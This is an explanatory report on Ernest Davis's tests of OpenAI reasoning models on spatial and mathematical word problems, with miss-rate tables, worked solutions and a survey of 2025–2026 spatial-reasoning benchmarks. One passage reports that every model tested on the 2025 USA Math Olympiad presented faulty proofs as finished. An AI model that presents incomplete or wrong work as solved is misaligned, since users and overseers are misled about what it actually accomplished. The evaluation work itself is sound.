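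The two near misses that Davis did not count, A.12 and A.20, were also small errors. In A.12, the pendulum's bob is rising at only about 0.30 meters per second when someone cuts the cord, so reversing that motion shortens the flight by 0.06 seconds. In A.20, Joe's bank account holds roughly $129,000 and Jim's $128,000 after 52 years, and Jim's is ahead a year later.

### How strong is the evidence for a spatial weakness?

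Eleven misses out of 15 sounds decisive, but most of the problems in the test were spatial to begin with. Apart from the seven sorting questions, the whole Calculation-Free set is about positions, directions and distances. In the other two sets, the labels that Davis and Aaronson gave the problems in 2023 mark 19 as involving geometry, vectors or trigonometry. Sorting all 105 problems this way gives the following miss rates:

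| Set | Spatial problems missed | Other problems missed |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary Numerical | 6 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Calculation-Free | 5 of 46 | 0 of 7 |
| Motivated Numerical | 0 of 3 | 2 of 17 |
| Total | 11 of 65 (17%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |

o1-preview missed spatial problems somewhat more often, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. The difference is larger in the Arbitrary Numerical set, where guessing hardly helps. Even there, if the eight misses were distributed at random, six or more would be on spatial problems about one time in nine.

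The kinds of errors o1-preview made are more informative than the number. When it dropped a factor of $\pi^2$, the calculation was otherwise on track. But on the eclipse questions and A.32, it got the basic situation wrong, a mistake a person could often avoid by drawing a quick sketch.

The weakness was also inconsistent. o1-preview correctly answered all 14 satellite questions in the Calculation-Free set, which also require reasoning in three dimensions. This may be because many of them follow from a general rule, such as the fact that the plane of an orbit always passes through the center of the earth, while the eclipse questions require keeping track of where a particular observer is standing. With so few problems, though, this is only a guess.

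### Right answers that could hide a gap

A correct answer doesn't always mean that the model can handle the spatial relationship in question. Someone guessing on the seven yes-or-no distance questions would have a 1 in 16 chance of doing at least as well as o1-preview. Of the $2^7 = 128$ possible sets of answers, one has no mistakes and seven have a single mistake.

On the clockwise questions, the three answers that Davis collected do show a working method, but one that avoids picturing a map. The signed-area formula that o1-preview used is known as the "shoelace" formula. With each city's longitude as $x$ and its latitude as $y$, the area for three cities is

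$$\tfrac12\left[(x_1y_2-x_2y_1)+(x_2y_3-x_3y_2)+(x_3y_1-x_1y_3)\right].$$

A positive result means counterclockwise and a negative one means clockwise. This method works for Davis's twelve questions because all the cities are in the Western Hemisphere. It can fail for a route that crosses the 180° line in the Pacific, where longitude jumps from 180° E to 180° W.

Davis suggested San Francisco, Tokyo and Perth as a test. Their coordinates are roughly (−122.4, 37.8), (139.7, 35.7) and (115.9, −32.0), and the formula gives about −8,900, or clockwise. It places San Francisco far west of Tokyo, on the other side of Europe and Africa, rather than east of it across the Pacific. Changing San Francisco's longitude to 237.6, which is the same place measured eastward, gives about +3,300, or counterclockwise, which is correct.

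o1-preview might have noticed the problem and adjusted the longitude. Davis did not ask it, because he was rerunning only the original questions. He also left two other ideas untried. One was to describe a trip around the borders of France and ask which way the traveler went. The other was to ask which way the pen is moving at the end of drawing a 6, a question that gives the model no coordinates to look up.

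## Did later models overcome the same weaknesses?

Later models overcame some of these weaknesses. In June 2025, Davis tested two newer OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which solved several kinds of problem that o1-preview had missed. But like o1-preview, they failed the satellite problem (A.32), and they also failed a new problem that a person can solve with a rough sketch.

*A set of 20 handcrafted problems* (Davis, 2025) combines three problems from the earlier sets with 17 new ones, nearly all pure math. Davis wanted problems that were a little unusual but that a talented, though not stellar, math major could solve with a calculator and a sketch. He ran o3 once and o4-mini-high (o4-mini set to reason at greater length) twice, with and without ChatGPT's web search.

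| System | Score | Geometry problems missed, of 10 | Other problems missed, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 68–78% | 4 | 2⅓ |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 6 | 1 |
| o4-mini-high with web search | 83–86% | 2 | 1⅓ |

The ranges depend on partial credit. In the last two columns, incomplete proofs and misread questions get no credit. The geometry problems are those Davis labeled as geometry. Most of the misses were again on spatial problems, although the best system's misses were split fairly evenly between spatial and non-spatial problems.

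All three systems solved the pendulum problem (A.12), which o1-preview had nearly solved, and the cube problem (A.19), which o1-preview had failed to solve. Both solutions had been online since 2023, so memory may have helped. But all three systems got the satellite problem wrong, even though its solution had been online just as long.

All three systems got the original version wrong by taking the satellite to be directly above 40° N both at the start and at the crossing. Davis then added the earth's radius and the satellite's height, so that the systems didn't have to work out the size of the orbit. This time they put the satellite in the plane of the 40° N circle at both moments, which would make the next crossing about 8:58 PM instead of the correct 2:19 PM. The systems could work with either position, but they never used both in the same solution.

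They did better on a trap like the one in A.10, the photon problem with an infinite answer. Davis asked for the smallest and largest values of

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\frac{e^{-x^2}}{1-e^{-(x-a)^2}}\,dx$$

when $a$ is between 100 and 101. Near $x=a$, the denominator is about $(x-a)^2$. The numerator there is a decimal point followed by more than 4,300 zeros, but it is still positive, so the integral is infinite for every $a$. All three systems saw this. It is encouraging, but Davis worried that the problem was fairly standard, and he didn't rerun A.10 itself.

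### The two lines

Davis was most struck by another failure, on the following problem. Region U lies between $x=-5$ and $x=-4$, and region V lies between $x=4$ and $x=5$. One line cuts each region in half by area. A second line has one third of U and three quarters of V below it. The task is to find where the two lines can cross.

The second line has less of U below it than the first, and more of V, so it must run lower than the first somewhere in U and higher somewhere in V. If the lines crossed at $x=5$ or farther right, one would be above the other across both regions, and the shares of U and V below the line would change in the same direction. The same is true of a crossing at $x=-5$ or farther left. So the lines must cross strictly between −5 and 5. Every value in that range is possible for some choice of regions.

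All three systems answered that the lines could cross at any $x$. o3 gave no reason, and o4-mini-high gave vague, incoherent proofs.

Yet all three proved that a pentagon with sides of 3, 2, 2, 2 and 3 fits inside an ellipse 10 long and 5 wide, a proof that had taken Davis three hours. o3 first misread the question, and Davis had to clarify it. The models used a theorem of Cauchy's that Davis didn't know. It implies that the pentagon's average width over all directions is at most its perimeter divided by π, or 3.82. So the pentagon is at most 3.82 wide in some direction. Its width at right angles to that is at most half its perimeter, or 6, so it fits in a 6 by 3.82 rectangle, which fits in the ellipse.

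Perhaps the pentagon problem was easier for them because a known theorem provides most of the solution. The two-line problem requires only a correct idea of how the lines and regions are arranged.

Davis concluded that the technology had "largely mastered math at this level", meaning that it would take a lot of work to assemble a varied set of such problems that the best system couldn't solve. He still saw significant gaps in its understanding, and he considered an unsystematic set of 20 problems too small for any stronger conclusion. He is not a mathematician, has never taught math, and was the only person to try the problems, so his estimates of their difficulty are guesses.

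The benefit of web search is also unclear. With search turned on, o4-mini-high solved four more problems, but none of those answers showed signs that the model had looked anything up, and the only answer that cited web pages was wrong.

### Davis's public forecasts

Davis was more pessimistic that spring. In *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated* (2025), he and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a prominent AI skeptic, discussed a test of six reasoning models on the 2025 USA Math Olympiad. Researchers had given the models the problems within hours of the contest, so there was almost no chance that the models had trained on them. Experts marked the proofs, and no model scored above 5%.

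Davis and Marcus didn't think the low scores were shameful, since many research mathematicians would struggle with these problems. They were more concerned that every model presented its faulty proofs as finished, whereas human contestants usually know when they haven't solved a problem. They considered it more important for models to learn to give up than to solve more olympiad problems. The economist Kevin Bryan had objected that better prompts might have produced better results. Davis and Marcus replied that he needed to show evidence, that most users aren't experts in prompting, and that high-school contestants don't need to be coaxed into thinking hard.

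In July, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their systems had each solved five problems on the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Davis and Marcus (2025), in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, called this "awfully impressive". They also pointed out that 26 students had done better and that neither company had explained how its system worked. Just before publishing, they added that two researchers had got Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the same five problems with careful prompting, though two needed specific hints. This result supported Bryan's point about prompts, but it didn't show that models could recognize their own failures.

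In the same essay, Davis and Marcus dismissed as "pure fantasy" a forecast by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, that AI "world-class mathematicians" would exist within a year. In their view, AI had autonomously proved only one theorem of even middling importance, in 1996.

In May 2026, about ten months after that dismissal, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Schmidt's wording still leaves room for argument, and *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, an August 2026 Schneier on Security essay that recounts this result, rated AI models far below experienced academic mathematicians. But Schmidt was much closer to being right than Davis and Marcus about whether AI would soon settle important open problems.

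In June 2026, *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reported that four AI systems between them produced acceptable proofs for seven of ten unpublished research problems, although referees often found that the proofs glossed over the hardest steps. By September, Baker was responding to news of an AI-assisted solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize, in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026).

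### Spatial reasoning in 2026

Progress on spatial reasoning is harder to judge. Davis's problems were all in words, so text-only tests are the closest comparison. The best models now do very well on these tests when the positions are explicit and the rules are simple.

In Snorkel AI's *SnorkelSpatial*, a board and the particles on it go through 10 to 200 moves and rotations, and the model must then report where something is or which way it faces. o3 scored 77% on the 330 problems, GPT-5 scored 74%, and the later GPT-5.4 scored 99%. Snorkel AI has since archived the test.

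*CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tested models on spatial relations, such as whether a block fits through the gap between two others. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 99 to 100% of the questions correctly when given the objects' coordinates and a written definition of each relation.

Long sequences of changes are still difficult. In *Grid-Bench*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) gave models a grid of about 250 cells and a list of changes, such as reflecting a region or sliding objects until they hit something. The models had to write out the entire final grid without tools. GPT-5.6 Sol got every cell right 95% of the time after one change but only 13% of the time after 64. A low error rate per change could produce a drop this large. A model that made an uncorrected mistake on 3% of the changes would finish with a perfect grid only about 14% of the time, since $0.97^{64}\approx 0.14$.

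Neither coordinates nor explicit rules test the step where o3 and o4-mini went wrong on the satellite problem, which was turning an ordinary description into the right layout. The tests that come closer to this mostly used older or smaller models:

- Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?*, wrote more than 3,800 questions about scenes described in text. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 59.5%, against 74.4% for people. It matched people on questions about how a scene looks from another viewpoint (73% against 71%) but not on mental rotation (45% against 68%).
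- Jiang, Qin and Li (2026), in *SpatialText*, used written descriptions of real rooms. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 81%, but most of the other models were small, and many of those did far worse.
- Yilmaz, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *MentalBlackboard*, described a sheet of paper that someone folds and punches, then asked where the holes would be after unfolding. No model got more than 25% of the text versions exactly right. The newest one tested was GPT-5.1.
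- Cohn and Blackwell (2025), in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions*, asked 28 models about compass directions. Even the reasoning models were not reliable on every question.

One example from Jiang and colleagues closely resembles Davis's eclipse questions. A person lies face up with their head to the north. Their left hand is to the east, but models often place it to the west, apparently because "left" and "west" go together on a map. As with the far side of the moon, the usual answer is wrong because the observer is in an unusual position.

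These scores may already be out of date. GPT-5.4 scored 25 points higher than GPT-5 on the Snorkel test, and none of these text-only tests included the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

Tests with images show a clearer weakness, but they also measure how well a model reads a picture. In *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 averaged 43 on eight visual benchmarks, compared with 86 for people, on a scale where guessing scores zero. In Dan's test, the three models that were nearly perfect with coordinates answered only 76 to 86% of questions correctly when given pictures. They tended to rely on how things looked in the image, so they judged a block near the camera too wide for a gap farther away.

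GPT-6 Astra was similarly uneven. In *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026), a November test on recorded scenes, it answered 98% of questions about height correctly but only 27% of those about distance. Numerical answers about distance had to be within 10% of the true value, or within 10 centimeters for short distances, a standard many people would also find hard to meet.

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of Davis's 105 problems on a 2026 model. Davis's list of experiments had none as of January 2026, and the closest he has come to one is reusing three of the problems in 2025. A rerun would now be hard to interpret, because the questions and answers have been online for more than three years. New versions of the problems would be more informative, such as one asking what an astronaut sees from the far side of Phobos, a moon that always keeps the same face toward Mars.
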